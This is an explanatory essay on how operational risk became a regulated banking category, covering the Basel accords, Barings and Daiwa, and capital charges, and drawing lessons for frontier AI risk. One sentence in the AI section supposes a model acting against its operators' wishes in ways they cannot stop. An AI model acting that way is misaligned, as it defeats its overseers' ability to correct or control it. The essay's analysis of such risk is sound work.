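# How operational risk became a regulated risk category, and what that implies for AI risk

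## What a risk category is and how banks hold capital against risk

Operational risk is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Examples include a clerk sending a payment twice, a trader hiding losses, a computer failure and a fine for mis-selling. *The Invention of Operational Risk* (Power, 2003) recounts that in the early 1990s bankers used the term as a catch-all for whatever lay outside lending losses and market losses. By 2004 the main banking supervisors had agreed on a definition and on a rule that each bank had to calculate a figure for its operational risk and fund itself with at least that much capital.

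A risk category is a named class of risk that organizations define, assign to someone, record and report on. The hazards usually exist before the category does. Banks had dealt with fraud, unreliable computers and lawsuits for many years before they grouped them under the term "operational risk". In Power's account, the term made these problems, which had belonged to back offices and internal auditors, the concern of senior managers and supervisors.

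The developers of the most capable AI models, and the governments that monitor them, are now attempting something similar with the harms those models might cause. Supervisors could tie operational risk to bank capital, a feature peculiar to banking that partly determines how much AI developers and governments can learn from the banks.

### Capital and the 1988 accord

A bank funds its loans and other assets mostly with money it borrows from depositors and bond investors and has to pay back. The rest of the funding is its capital, which is what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. Farag, Harland and Nixon warn in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, that the common phrase "holding capital" is misleading. Capital is a way of funding assets, and the money has normally been lent out.

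A bank might have £100 of loans, funded by £92 of deposits and £8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay £5, the loans are worth £95 and capital falls to £3, because the bank still owes its depositors £92. The shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay £10, the bank owes £92 against assets of £90 and is insolvent. Capital can absorb losses because shareholders have no right to their money back while the bank stays in business, and the bank can skip their dividend. In exchange, shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, which makes capital more expensive for the bank than deposits.

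Without regulation, banks would probably hold less capital than is best for everyone else. Governments insure deposits, lend to banks in trouble and sometimes rescue them. Farag and colleagues explain that depositors and investors who expect a rescue do not press the bank to be careful, so it can borrow cheaply while taking large risks, and taxpayers bear part of the cost. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. One bank's failure can also bring down others that lent to it, or frighten depositors at banks that merely resemble it. A minimum capital requirement makes shareholders pay first and cover more of the losses.

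The first such international minimum came in July 1988 from a committee of central bankers and supervisors from the Group of Ten industrial countries and Luxembourg, meeting in Basel (which the committee then spelled "Basle"). The committee cannot make law, so national authorities write its standards into their own rules. The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) gives two aims, to make the international banking system sounder and to reduce the advantage that banks in lenient countries had over banks in strict ones. By the end of 1992, international banks were to have capital of at least 8 per cent of their weighted assets. At least half of that was to be core capital, meaning shares and published reserves.

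Banks used five weights, from 0 to 100 per cent, in place of a measurement of risk. A loan to a private company was weighted at 100 per cent, so a bank needed £8 of capital for every £100 it lent. A home mortgage was weighted at 50 per cent, because mortgages had a very low record of loss in most countries, and needed £4 per £100. A loan to a bank in an OECD country was weighted at 20 per cent and needed £1.60, while a loan to an OECD government was usually weighted at zero and needed no capital. The committee admitted that these weights were broad-brush judgements.

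According to Power, the only rationale for the 8 per cent was that it seemed broadly to match what banks already held, although Japanese banks tended to hold less. It was not based on an estimate of how much banks might lose. Supervisors can therefore set a capital requirement for a risk before they can measure it, as they did in 1988. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that 8 per cent is still the basic minimum for every British bank, with further minimums and buffers on top. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee now puts the right level for the system as a whole at about 13 per cent of weighted assets, down from its previous benchmark of 14, counting only the better-quality "tier 1" capital.

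### How a second and a third risk entered the ratio

The 1988 ratio dealt with credit risk, the risk that a borrower or other party to a contract fails to pay. The committee left the treatment of other risks, including interest rate, exchange rate, investment and concentration risk, largely to national supervisors, and did not list operational risk among them.

Market risk, the risk of losses from movements in market prices, got its own capital charge through an amendment published in January 1996. For the first time, banks could use their own models to set the charge. Under the method described in the Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank estimates each day the loss that its trading positions have only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding over ten days. The charge is the higher of the previous day's estimate and three times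 the average estimate over the last sixty business days. Bankers complained about the multiplier of three, but the committee kept it, arguing that extreme price movements are more common than the models assume and that the past is not always a good guide to the future.

The amendment also set out how to add market risk to credit risk. Market risk produces a capital charge directly, whereas credit risk produces weighted assets, so the committee multiplied the market risk charge by 12.5, the reciprocal of 8 per cent, and counted the result as if it were weighted assets. A charge of £2 million becomes £25 million of weighted assets, and 8 per cent of £25 million is £2 million again. Any risk could enter the ratio this way as long as someone supplied a monetary figure for it. The 2004 revision known as Basel II, published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee),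 added operational risk using the same multiplier.

The capital calculation treats market, credit and operational risk alike, but banks can't manage them in the same way. A bank can remove a market risk by closing the position or a credit risk by selling the loan, and in both cases it has a fair idea of how much it could lose. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2014), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, stress that a bank can't remove operational risk like this because it comes with every activity and product, and that nobody knows the most a rogue trader could lose. In the Basel II disclosures of banks outside the United States, they found that operational risk had grown from about 9 per cent of total risk in 2008 to 13 per cent in 2012.

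### Expected loss, unexpected loss and the 99.9th percentile

Supervisors do not intend capital to cover ordinary losses. A bank with thousands of borrowers knows that some will default every year, and the average yearly loss is its expected loss. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee calculated the expected loss on a loan as the product of three factors: the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, the amount outstanding at default, and the share of that amount the bank fails to recover. For a £10,000 loan with a 2 per cent chance of default and a 40 per cent loss on default, the expected loss is 0.02 × £10,000 × 0.4, or £80 a year.

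Banks regard this as a cost of doing business and charge for it. Farag and colleagues imagine a bank that lends £1 to each of a hundred people and expects to lose five of the loans entirely. Ignoring other costs, it has to charge about 5.3 per cent interest to get its £100 back, because each of the other 95 borrowers must repay about £1.053.

Unexpected loss is the amount by which losses in a bad year exceed the average. Interest payments may absorb some of it, but customers would not pay rates high enough to cover the worst years, so banks also need capital. A bank could in principle lose its whole loan book, but funding every loan entirely with capital to guard against that would be very wasteful. Supervisors therefore choose a probability of failure that they are willing to accept. Basel II set it at one in a thousand per year for credit risk and for banks' own operational risk models,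 which corresponds to the 99.9th percentile of yearly losses.

An invented bank shows how this works. Suppose its possible losses next year follow this pattern:

| Loss in the year | Years out of 1,000 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 900 | £1.80 million |
| £10 million | 90 | £0.90 million |
| £50 million | 9 | £0.45 million |
| £400 million | 1 | £0.40 million |

The expected loss is the sum of the last column, £3.55 million. Only one year in a thousand is worse than £50 million, so £50 million is the 99.9th percentile. If the bank covers the expected loss out of its income, it needs capital for the remaining £46.45 million. At the 99th percentile, where ten years in a thousand may be worse, the loss is £10 million and the capital needed is £6.45 million. Moving from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile therefore multiplies the capital requirement by about seven.

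The answer also depends heavily on events that hardly anyone has seen. If the £400 million loss occurred in two years out of a thousand instead of one, the 99.9th percentile would rise from £50 million to £400 million. No bank has records long enough to tell those two cases apart. The Basel Committee chose such a high percentile partly to allow for errors in banks' own estimates, but this helps with small errors much more than with one of this sort.

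The percentile does not depend, however, on how bad the thousandth year is. If the worst loss were £4 billion, the 99.9th percentile would still be £50 million. Required capital would even fall slightly, to £42.85 million, because the bank subtracts its average loss, which would be higher. Bank supervisors can tolerate this because they accept that a bank will occasionally fail, and they have deposit insurance and other arrangements for when one does. The percentile would be an odd measure for a risk that people worry about mainly because of how bad the thousandth year could be.

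### Six markers of an institutionalized category

Market risk after 1996 was plainly an institutionalized category, and operational risk in 1990 plainly was not. The cases in between need a test. Power builds his account around three things that banks and supervisors fought over: what operational risk meant, which losses counted as data, and how far anyone could quantify it. Around those disputes there were also managers who acquired the job, a charge that banks had to fund, and supervisors who inspected the results. Sorting all this gives six markers. No regulator drew up the list. It is a yardstick made for this comparison out of the operational risk history, and someone who started from aviation or nuclear power might well want to add a seventh, such as a licence. Market risk meets all six:

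| Marker | What to look for | Market risk after 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Shared wording that settles which events belong | Losses from movements in market prices |
| Owner | A person or unit who answers for the risk | A head of market risk, as at the Royal Bank of Scotland |
| Data | Records in a comparable form over time | At least a year of market prices |
| Standard | Written requirements for measuring and managing the risk | A ten-day loss at the 99th percentile, with rules on the bank's risk process |
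| Price or penalty | A cost that rises with the risk or with neglect of it | A capital charge, usually three times the average estimate |
| Outside checking | Someone independent who tests the organization's figures | Supervisors review comparisons of estimates with actual results and raise the multiplier if they are poor |

The markers affect one another, sometimes for the worse. The wording of a definition, for instance, settles who owns a risk. Drawing on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, Power argues that people set the limits of operational risk partly by asking whom it makes sense to blame. It would make no sense, for example, to blame the head of information security for a change in tax law. Putting a price on risk can make the data less reliable, because a department whose capital charge rises with every loss it reports has a reason to hide losses or report them as credit risk. So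 it matters how well a marker works as well as whether it exists. A category may have a definition, a committee and a quarterly report even though outsiders can't tell whether its figures mean anything.

### Frontier AI risk and who bears the loss

Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Legislators and standards bodies have been writing their own definitions since 2023, and these differ in what they cover. Only the broadest include ordinary AI failures. If a bank's chatbot quotes a customer the wrong interest rate, the bank has an operational loss, which the existing risk category handles well.

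Operational risk and AI risk differ mainly in who bears the loss. When a trader hides losses or a payment system fails, the bank loses money, records the loss in its accounts, and its shareholders pay. Much of the harm that banks do to customers also ends up in the accounts, through the law. The Basel II definition, as it appears in Better Regulation's *V. Operational Risk*, excludes strategic and reputational risk but includes legal risk, which covers fines, penalties and private settlements. Ames and colleagues mention the $25 billion settlement between American states and five large mortgage servicers, and the $5.8 billion that banks had by then paid in penalties for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. In those cases other people suffered the original harm, and regulators and courts turned part of it into losses that banks could record and fund.

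When a bank fails, its shareholders lose first, though taxpayers can end up paying too, and capital rules exist for that reason. With a frontier model, the worst harms would fall first on people who have no contract with the developer and may never have used the model. The developer's accounts would show little of that harm until a court or a government assigned it a share of the cost, and it could not pay more than it had. Even if a developer carefully recorded every loss it had suffered and held enough capital to cover those losses up to the 99.9th percentile, its records and capital would leave out nearly all of the harm that worries people.

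## 1991 to 1998: a leftover category gets a name

While bankers still used "operational risk" as a leftover category, accountants gave a similar phrase an official use. Power traces "operations risk" to *Internal control, integrated framework*, a draft that COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing associations, released for comment in March 1991. Coopers & Lybrand, a large accounting firm, had done the study. It covered internal control, the checks by which a company keeps its operations, records and legal compliance in order, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. According to the summary in *Internal Control Integrated Framework*, the framework has staff report weaknesses upwards, with serious ones going to top management and the board.

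Banking supervisors took up the phrase in July 1994, in guidance on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). The Basle Committee's *Risk Management Guidelines for Derivatives* (1994) listed operations risk alongside credit, market, liquidity and legal risk, and defined it as the risk of unexpected loss from faulty information systems or weak internal controls. The committee admitted that banks would find this risk hard to quantify and suggested that they work through scenarios instead, such as a power cut, a doubling in the number of trades, or a mistake in the pricing software. It also told banks to keep the people who record and settle trades separate from the people who make them. In the same month, the international body of securities regulators (IOSCO) issued a companion paper on "operational and financial risk", which the British Columbia Securities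 Commission's *Joint Release of IOSCO/BIS Derivatives Papers* (1994) passed on to Canadian firms.

Operational risk had a definition and recommended controls seven months before Barings failed, but these covered only derivatives and carried no capital charge.

### Barings and Daiwa

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. In 1992 Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of its futures subsidiary in Singapore. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Leeson had permission to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have left the bank with little exposure to rises or falls in prices. Instead, he bet on the direction of prices, mainly that Japanese shares would rise.

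Leeson also ran the back office, which processes the paperwork of trading, so he could change the records of his own trades and hide the losses in a secret account. Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, told Parliament on 18 July 1995 that the cumulative losses had exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed on 26 February 1995 (Hansard, 1995). Closing out the remaining positions raised the total to £927 million. Barings' recorded capital was about £350 million.

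Clarke was presenting the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Board found that London had sent Singapore the money to cover the losses without matching the requests to known trades. Managers believed they were lending the money to clients, but the supposed loans exceeded £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, and the credit committee never reviewed them. Managers also did not question why a nearly riskless business was so profitable. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but management left him in charge of it. He nominally reported to several managers, none of whom accepted responsibility for him that year. The Singapore practice of Coopers & Lybrand, the firm behind the COSO study, judged the subsidiary's controls satisfactory.

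The £827 million loss could be filed under any of the three risk headings. The money was lost because Japanese share prices fell, which makes it a market loss. London's books showed much of it as advances to clients, which would make it a credit loss. It became an operational loss only because people decided that the missing check on the trader was what mattered.

The second case came to light in September 1995, when Daiwa, a Japanese bank, reported that its New York branch had lost $1.1 billion on bonds. Toshihide Iguchi, the trader responsible, also did the accounting for his trades. Helfer's *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* (1995), the Senate testimony of the head of the American deposit insurer, dates the losses back to 1983. Iguchi hid them by selling securities from the branch's custody accounts, where it held investments for safekeeping, and falsifying the custody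 records.

Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told senators that American examiners had instructed Daiwa to end Iguchi's dual role but had not suspected what it might be hiding; "some clues were missed", as the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995) reported. Helfer testified that branch managers had assured the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated trading from custody when they had not. Daiwa's senior management learned of the losses on 24 July 1995 and kept them from the American authorities for almost two months. Regulators then ended all the bank's operations in the United States.

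Both banks had therefore failed at the same elementary control, and both had been advised to fix it. Examiners visited Daiwa's American trust subsidiary ten times between 1984 and 1994 and criticised its controls every time, but the company still hid a separate $97 million loss from them. Helfer said they missed it because bank examinations are not designed to catch fraud by people determined to defeat them.

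### Consultants, staff and two surveys

The Reserve Bank of Australia published its summary of the Barings inquiry nine months after the collapse. The summary covers separation of duties, reporting lines and internal audit, but never uses the phrase "operational risk". *Smooth operators wage war on risk* (Phillips 1996) reported that by December 1996 consultants were using Barings to sell operational risk services. Price Waterhouse compared the Barings collapse with a fire in the Channel Tunnel, a computer breakdown at the London ambulance service and a disastrous air-fare promotion by Hoover. The firm had also built a database of companies that had suffered severe operational failures in the previous three and a half years, with losses totalling $700 billion. With a term broad enough to cover such different events, it could have reached almost any total. Price Waterhouse knew the Barings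 case well because two of its consultants had compiled the Singapore government's report on it, according to *Risk* magazine's *Barings Report Attacks 'Institutional Incompetence'*.

Some banks were already hiring for operational risk. Barclays had a director of group operational risk, Paul Dorey, who had sought advice from Shell and the nuclear industry and put operational risk at 15 per cent of the bank's total risk exposure. A spokesman for the chemicals company ICI, unimpressed, told Phillips that the approach was "old-fashioned common sense". But that July the Bank of England's head of banking supervision had written to City banks to complain that many were still blurring the line between traders and back office.

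In March 1997 the British Bankers' Association and Coopers & Lybrand jointly surveyed operational risk. Power records only that they explored several definitions, so the survey is better evidence of who was interested in the subject than of what banks were doing about it. Coopers & Lybrand had already researched the COSO framework and audited Barings.

The Basle Committee's *Operational Risk Management* (1998) reports that a working group interviewed about thirty major banks and found no agreed definition of operational risk. Many banks still meant any risk that was not market or credit risk, while some meant losses from human or technical error. A year later, 48 per cent of the firms in an industry survey still used the first kind of definition, according to Euromoney's *Risk management*.

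Nearly all the banks in the 1998 interviews held the head of each business line responsible for managing operational risk. About half also had a manager formally responsible for measuring and monitoring it. Power describes these managers as independent of the business lines, but the committee did not. It presented the figure as a shortfall, saying such appointments were "far from universal". Few banks measured the risk regularly. Many lacked data on their own losses over time, and only a handful would admit to large losses. The bankers nevertheless reported bigger budgets and more attention from boards, and some said that treating operational risk as a formal discipline was a way to get that attention. Most thought it too early for supervisors to prescribe measurement methods.

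### Power's invention thesis

In Power's account, the Basel Committee was already reconsidering the scope of its 1988 capital rules before Barings failed, so he rejects the idea that Leeson created operational risk. Once "operational risk" was a separate heading, supervisors and consultants gave it a history by retelling earlier disasters, including Barings and Daiwa, as examples of it. Power compares Leeson with Robert Maxwell, the publisher whose frauds became the standard story in British debates about corporate governance. He published the final version of the argument in the *Review of International Political Economy* in 2005.

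The 1994 derivatives guidelines support the claim about timing, since the committee had named and defined operational risk before the Barings scandal. They do not show that the committee meant to charge capital for it across the whole bank. Descriptions of Barings changed between November 1995 and December 1996, which fits the claim about retelling, but two documents written for different readers are thin evidence of a general shift.

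Power's evidence is weaker than his confident argument suggests. In the annual reports of ten major banks in Australia, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, he found that eight first mentioned operational risk in 1998 or later. He calls the sample non-systematic and does not name the banks or explain how he chose them. Annual reports can also lag well behind practice, as the Barclays director in post by 1996 suggests. A bank that first mentioned operational risk in 1998 might have been following the supervisors, or it might have spent three years absorbing what happened to Barings.

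The argument about blame that Power takes from Mary Douglas does not depend on those ten reports, because there was plenty of blame to assign after Barings collapsed. The Independent reported in July 1995 that Eddie George, the governor of the Bank of England, put overwhelming responsibility on Leeson and tried to limit the blame inside the Bank to a single official. In *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’*, a critic complained that the inquiry had shifted the blame to those two men. MPs had laughed when Clarke told them that regulatory arrangements "are only as good as the people who carry them out".

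Describing the Barings collapse as an "operational risk failure" rather than the work of a "rogue trader" shifts the blame from Leeson to the directors who let him settle his own trades and ignored the auditors who objected. Power sees the Basel reforms as largely an effort to hold senior managers accountable in this way. A payment error might be the fault of the technicians who run the system, but Barings and Daiwa were failures of oversight by senior managers.

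### How vagueness helped

After a decade of discussion, Goodhart (2001) still called the subject "extremely hard to define" in *Operational Risk*. The committee was by then consulting on an official definition. Power thinks the difficulty made the category more important, because so many people could see their own work as part of it.

Internal auditors had long checked whether staff followed procedures, a job with little prestige in a bank. Once a missing procedure could count as the cause of an £827 million loss, they had a claim on the board's time that, Power writes, they could not have dreamed of in the 1980s. Lawyers began to describe contract disputes and lawsuits as "legal risk", a branch of operational risk, and could offer to manage it as well as give advice. Specialists in settlement and payment systems did much the same. Power cites a 2001 industry conference, part of a series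 that began in 1998, that combined operational risk with making payments and settlements more efficient.

None of these people had to give up their old methods or agree with one another. A precise definition in 1995 would have excluded some of them, who would then have had little reason to promote the term. The loose definition also let operational risk extend over other kinds of risk. Power gives the example of a bank that fails to test its market risk models against extreme price movements. The loss would come from the market, but the failure to test can be called an operational risk. On that reading, the operational risk manager oversees the market risk department. One writer Power quotes warned of "lots of stepping on toes".

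Power says that by the end of the 1990s bankers and regulators talked about little besides operational risk, which is probably too strong. Yousef Valine, a risk manager at the American bank Wachovia, recalled in American Banker (2007) that few people had attended operational risk conferences five or six years earlier.

### Did the category simply follow the losses?

A plainer explanation is that banks were trading more, with more technology and in more places, and lost more when something went wrong. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994), a study by the auditors of the US Congress, found that at least $12.1 trillion of derivatives, by face value, were outstanding at the end of 1992, but cautioned that face value is a poor guide to the money at risk. The Basle Committee (1994) had been uneasy about the growth of banks' off-balance-sheet business since the mid-1980s. Its derivatives guidelines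 said the risks were old, but volume, complexity and technology were making them harder to manage. The speed of the Barings collapse fits this explanation. Leeson lost about £600 million in the last two months, after taking more than two years to lose the first £200 million.

Figures for operational losses seem to fit this account, but they depend on labels applied later. *Three Historical Spikes in Operational Risk Losses* reports that large losses jumped after American interest rates rose in 1994, again in 2001 and 2002, and again with the financial crisis that began in 2007, roughly tenfold each time. Somebody had to go back and decide which of the 1994 losses were operational, using a category that most banks adopted only after that year. If Power is right about the retelling, the figures are partly a product of it. Bankers in the mid-1990s could not have been reacting to them in any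 case, because many had no such records even in 1998.

Barings only partly fits the growth story. Futures let Leeson take positions far larger than the cash he put down, but the official inquiry did not find the business especially complex, and the controls that failed were basic.

Growth in the danger also does not explain why these risks were grouped together. It gives a bank good reason to hire more settlement clerks, buy better computers and investigate more fraud, but the bank can do all of that without putting one manager in charge of forged records, fires and lawsuits. Shell and the nuclear industry had dealt with hazards of this kind for decades as part of running the business. Power's account is most convincing in explaining the grouping. He does not measure whether the danger had grown, and it may well have.

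To decide between the two accounts, researchers could collect data on bank losses since about 1980 from court records, insurance claims and published accounts, classify the losses by one fixed rule, and divide them by the banks' income. A rise that began well before 1994 would favour the plain account. Appointment dates would also help if they showed that banks with recent large losses were the first to appoint operational risk managers. The Basel Committee's minutes from 1993 to early 1995 might show whether its members wanted a charge for other risks before they had heard of Leeson.

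It would be useful to compare banks with companies that traded heavily but had no banking supervisor. One example is Sumitomo, the Japanese trading house, whose 1996 copper-trading scandal consultants cited alongside Barings. If such companies took up operational risk as early as banks did, supervisors were not essential to its spread. Phillips found in 1996 that most of the firms taking it up were in finance, which supports Power's account, although banks also had credit and market risk departments to copy.

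## 1999 to 2004: regulators negotiate a definition and a capital charge

On 2 June 1999 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, proposed to replace its 1988 capital rules. *A new capital adequacy framework* (1999) had three "pillars": minimum capital requirements, reviews by supervisors, and market discipline, which depends on banks publishing enough for investors to judge them. Most bankers looked first at the changes for credit and market risk, but a proposal deep in the 62-page document would also charge banks for operational risk. *Operational Risk: Too Big to Ignore*, an article in the magazine Bank Director, reported that this charge could require as much as $126 billion from the world's hundred largest banks.

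The committee explained its reasons in a January 2001 consultative document, *Operational Risk*. It believed the 8 per cent ratio of 1988 left enough spare capital to cover fraud, computer failures and other risks that nobody had measured. The new credit rules would match capital more closely to each loan and leave less to spare, so the committee wanted an explicit charge for "other risks". Because most of these were very difficult to measure, it confined the charge to operational risk, where banks had made some progress.

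### What counted as an operational loss

The committee took its definition from the banks. Power traces it to a 1999 survey by three trade associations. In its own survey in 2000, the committee found that many banks already used the same or similar wording. The January 2001 version differed from the final text only in saying "direct or indirect loss" instead of "loss".

The definition is based on causes. The old leftover category gave managers no information about what had gone wrong, while the new wording included processes, people and systems, all of which somebody in the bank runs. If a borrower defaults and the bank can't seize the collateral because a clerk misfiled the contract, the loss looks like a credit loss, but a failed process contributed to it. The head of the clerk's department therefore has to answer for it along with the lending officer. For capital purposes, though, the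 committee told banks in September 2001 to leave such losses under credit risk, which kept them out of the operational risk charge.

The committee included external events in its definition of operational risk, which made managers responsible for whether the bank could keep working after a flood, even though nobody at the bank had caused it. Similarly, the committee held a bank ultimately responsible for controlling the risk when it paid another firm to process its transactions.

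Causes are hard to count, and the committee admitted that attempts to measure them were at the earliest stage. It therefore added a list of loss types so that banks could start collecting data. By September 2001 the list had become a grid of seven event types and eight business lines. Some losses could still fit more than one event type. Ames and colleagues later asked whether rigging the LIBOR benchmark was internal fraud or a bad business practice. Fraud would be blamed mainly on the traders, but a bad business practice would also be blamed on the managers who tolerated it.

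The committee used "indirect" losses to mean some of the costs that follow a failure, such as the cost of fixing it. It was undecided about near misses and losses that had not yet come to light. Banks complained that they could not tell what to record and might count the same loss twice, and the committee dropped "direct or indirect" from the definition in September 2001. The change made the records more manageable but narrowed what managers had to answer for. If a bank's computers fail for a day, the repair bill and any compensation can count as an operational loss. It is much harder to hold anyone responsible for the business lost when customers leave over the following year.

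Regulators kept legal risk in the definition of operational risk, at first only in a footnote. As a result, product designers and sales managers had to explain operational losses, as well as the people who process transactions. Bankers Trust, an American bank, lost $150 million in a dispute with the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, amid allegations that it had misrepresented the risk of the derivatives it sold. A bank can record and settle such a sale correctly and still owe the customer money.

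The committee's definition excluded strategic and reputational risk. Almost all the banks in its survey opposed a compulsory charge for strategic and business risk, though many chose to hold capital against it. Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, wondered what strategic risk might be. He reproduced a list of 21 notorious operational losses from the magazine Euromoney, which blamed three of them on "strategic failure", including Citibank's troubles in developing countries in 1987. Those three would probably fall outside the committee's definition, while the losses caused by rogue traders at Barings and Daiwa would fall within it. A board could therefore be responsible for an operational loss if it failed to supervise a trader, but not if it chose to enter a disastrous market.

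The exclusion suited senior managers, but there were also practical reasons for it. Supervisors would have struggled to separate a bad strategy from bad luck, and a charge on strategy would have involved them in commercial decisions. Critics answered that bad business conditions were the main reason any firm needs capital. The 2001 document still allowed supervisors to require changes in the senior managers responsible if a review found weak control of operational risk.

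*Minimum capital requirements for operational risk* later replaced the Basel II methods with a single formula but kept the definition.

### From 20 per cent to 12

The committee had too little loss data to calculate a charge, so it surveyed banks in 2000 about their own practice. Most respondents allocated 15 to 25 per cent of their economic capital (a bank's own estimate of the capital it needs) to operational risk. The committee took 20 per cent as the average and applied it to a different quantity, the minimum capital that regulators required.

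Goodhart thought regulators usually do this when they lack theory or evidence. They ask what the best banks do and then make every bank do it. The survey was small, and each bank had probably defined operational risk in its own way. The banks also arrived at their shares by different methods, and those working on statistical models complained that they lacked data. The 20 per cent was therefore closer to an average of the banks' opinions than to an estimate of losses.

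To turn it into a rule, the committee needed a measure that every bank could report. It chose gross income, which is what a bank earns from interest, fees and trading, minus the interest and fees it pays, but before deducting running costs and operational losses. On the committee's figures, 20 per cent of minimum capital came to about 30 per cent of gross income. For a typical bank with €1 billion of gross income, that would be about €300 million, out of minimum capital of about €1.5 billion.

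Many banks objected that this was far too high, and in June 2001 the regulators agreed. In September they announced a benchmark below 15 per cent of minimum capital, according to the trade press report *Basel regulators put op risk charge below 15%*. Later that month the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk* (2001) set it at 12 per cent. *Basel cuts op risk charge benchmark to 12%* reported that this meant a charge of 17 to 20 per cent of gross income. The typical bank would now need about €180 million. The Basel Committee's final framework, *Basel II* (2004), appeared on 10 June 2004 and set the charge at 15 per cent of gross income, or €150 million for the typical bank, half the original proposal.

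The committee gave two reasons for the cut to 12 per cent, both quoted in Calomiris and Herring's critique of the proposals. One was that "definitional differences" had inflated the 20 per cent figure. This is plausible, because some banks had probably counted business risks that the committee excluded. If so, the narrower definition justified a smaller charge. The other reason was that a 20 per cent charge would have raised total capital across the industry, which the committee had promised to keep constant, but this was unrelated to how much operational risk banks were running.

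Others thought even the reduced figure was too high. According to *A Constructive Review of Basel's Proposals on Operational Risk*, operational risk has a negligible impact in the vast majority of cases compared with credit, market or general business risk. Neither the committee nor its critics had the years of reliable loss records needed to show who was right.

### Three ways to calculate the charge

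Under the basic indicator approach, a bank multiplies its average annual gross income by 15 per cent. Under the standardized approach, it divides its income among eight business lines and applies a separate factor to each, such as 12 per cent for retail banking and 18 per cent for trading. The third option, the advanced measurement approach (AMA), lets a bank calculate the charge with its own model, using its loss records and other evidence.

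Take a bank with gross income of €1 billion. The basic indicator gives a charge of €150 million, whatever the bank does. If €600 million of the income comes from retail banking and €400 million from trading, the standardized approach gives €72 million for each, or €144 million in all. A bank with the proportions reversed would pay more:

| Source of the €1 billion | Basic indicator | Standardized approach |
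|---|---|---|
| €600 million retail, €400 million trading | €150 million | €72 million + €72 million = €144 million |
| €400 million retail, €600 million trading | €150 million | €48 million + €108 million = €156 million |

Neither method measures how well a bank is run. A bank that lets a trader settle his own trades, as Barings did, faces the same charge as a bank with the same income that forbids it. Income can even be a misleading measure of risk, because a trading unit that is losing money brings in less income and so appears to need less capital. This troubled the committee enough that it asked for suggestions.

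The evidence for the business-line factors was weak too. In January 2001 the committee took 20 per cent of the minimum capital of a sample of banks, shared it among the lines according to their estimated riskiness, and divided each share by the banks' volume of business in that line. It estimated riskiness from consultants' databases, a few banks' loss records and the supervisors' own impressions, and conceded that any such analysis was "bound to be very subjective". Only four of the 23 banks in the sample supplied figures for every line, and adding or removing a single bank could shift the factors significantly. When the committee repeated the exercise that September, it could not show statistically that the eight factors differed from one another.

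The committee intended the simple methods mainly as starting points. It meant to set the factors so that a typical bank's charge would fall with each move to a more sophisticated approach, and a bank that had moved up could not go back. Any bank could use the basic indicator approach. For the standardized approach, the January 2001 proposal required an independent operational risk function, regular reviews by internal auditors, an actively involved board, and loss records for each business line. For the most advanced method on offer, the bank also had to show that it used its loss data in running the business. The lower charge thus rewarded banks for giving operational risk an owner, data and checking, which are several of the markers of an institutionalized category.

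The first step saved banks little. A bank whose charge fell from €150 million to €144 million could still use the €6 million, so it would save only the difference between the returns that shareholders and depositors expect. If that difference is 10 percentage points, the saving is about €600,000 a year, which would not pay for much of a department. A bank that earned most of its income from trading would be worse off. Banks could expect to save more under the AMA. In 2001 the committee planned a floor on a bank's modelled charge, but in July 2002 it replaced this with temporary limits on how far credit and operational risk capital combined could fall.

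The committee also wanted total capital in the banking system to stay about the same and individual banks to gain by moving to advanced methods, and in late 2002 it ran a trial to check for both. These goals were hard to reconcile, because if most banks moved and held less capital, the total would fall unless other banks held more. American regulators avoided the question of incentives by requiring their large banks to use the AMA, although the Basel rules allowed a choice.

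### Goodhart's smoke-screen

Goodhart attributed the charge to the committee's wish to keep total capital constant. The new credit rules let banks hold less capital as a reward for using better models, so the authorities had to add capital elsewhere. He wrote that operational risk was "partly, just a smoke-screen for a cumulative add-on factor". He argued that regulators who wanted an add-on should say so and impose a simple one, "without all the bureaucratic paraphernalia".

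The committee had openly explained that better-measured credit risk would leave less of a buffer for other risks, and GlobalCapital's *THE EU ON CAPITAL ADEQUACY* reported that the European Commission gave the same reason for a separate charge. The September 2001 cut supports Goodhart more strongly, because the committee was adjusting the charge to reach a total it had already chosen. But a charge meant to keep up total capital can still change behaviour. To meet the committee's qualifying conditions, a bank had to appoint an operational risk manager and record its losses, which a plain add-on would not have made any bank do.

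In May 2001 Goodhart and six colleagues sent the committee *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001), in which they asked why operational risk needed regulating at all. Credit and market losses can spread from one bank to another because many banks hold similar loans and securities, but a fraud is usually confined to one bank. Goodhart observed that when Barings collapsed, nobody could guess which other bank employed a trader like Leeson, so there was no particular bank to run from. Shareholders, managers and bondholders bore the losses and depositors lost nothing. If a failure doesn't harm outsiders, the bank's owners can decide for themselves how much capital to hold.

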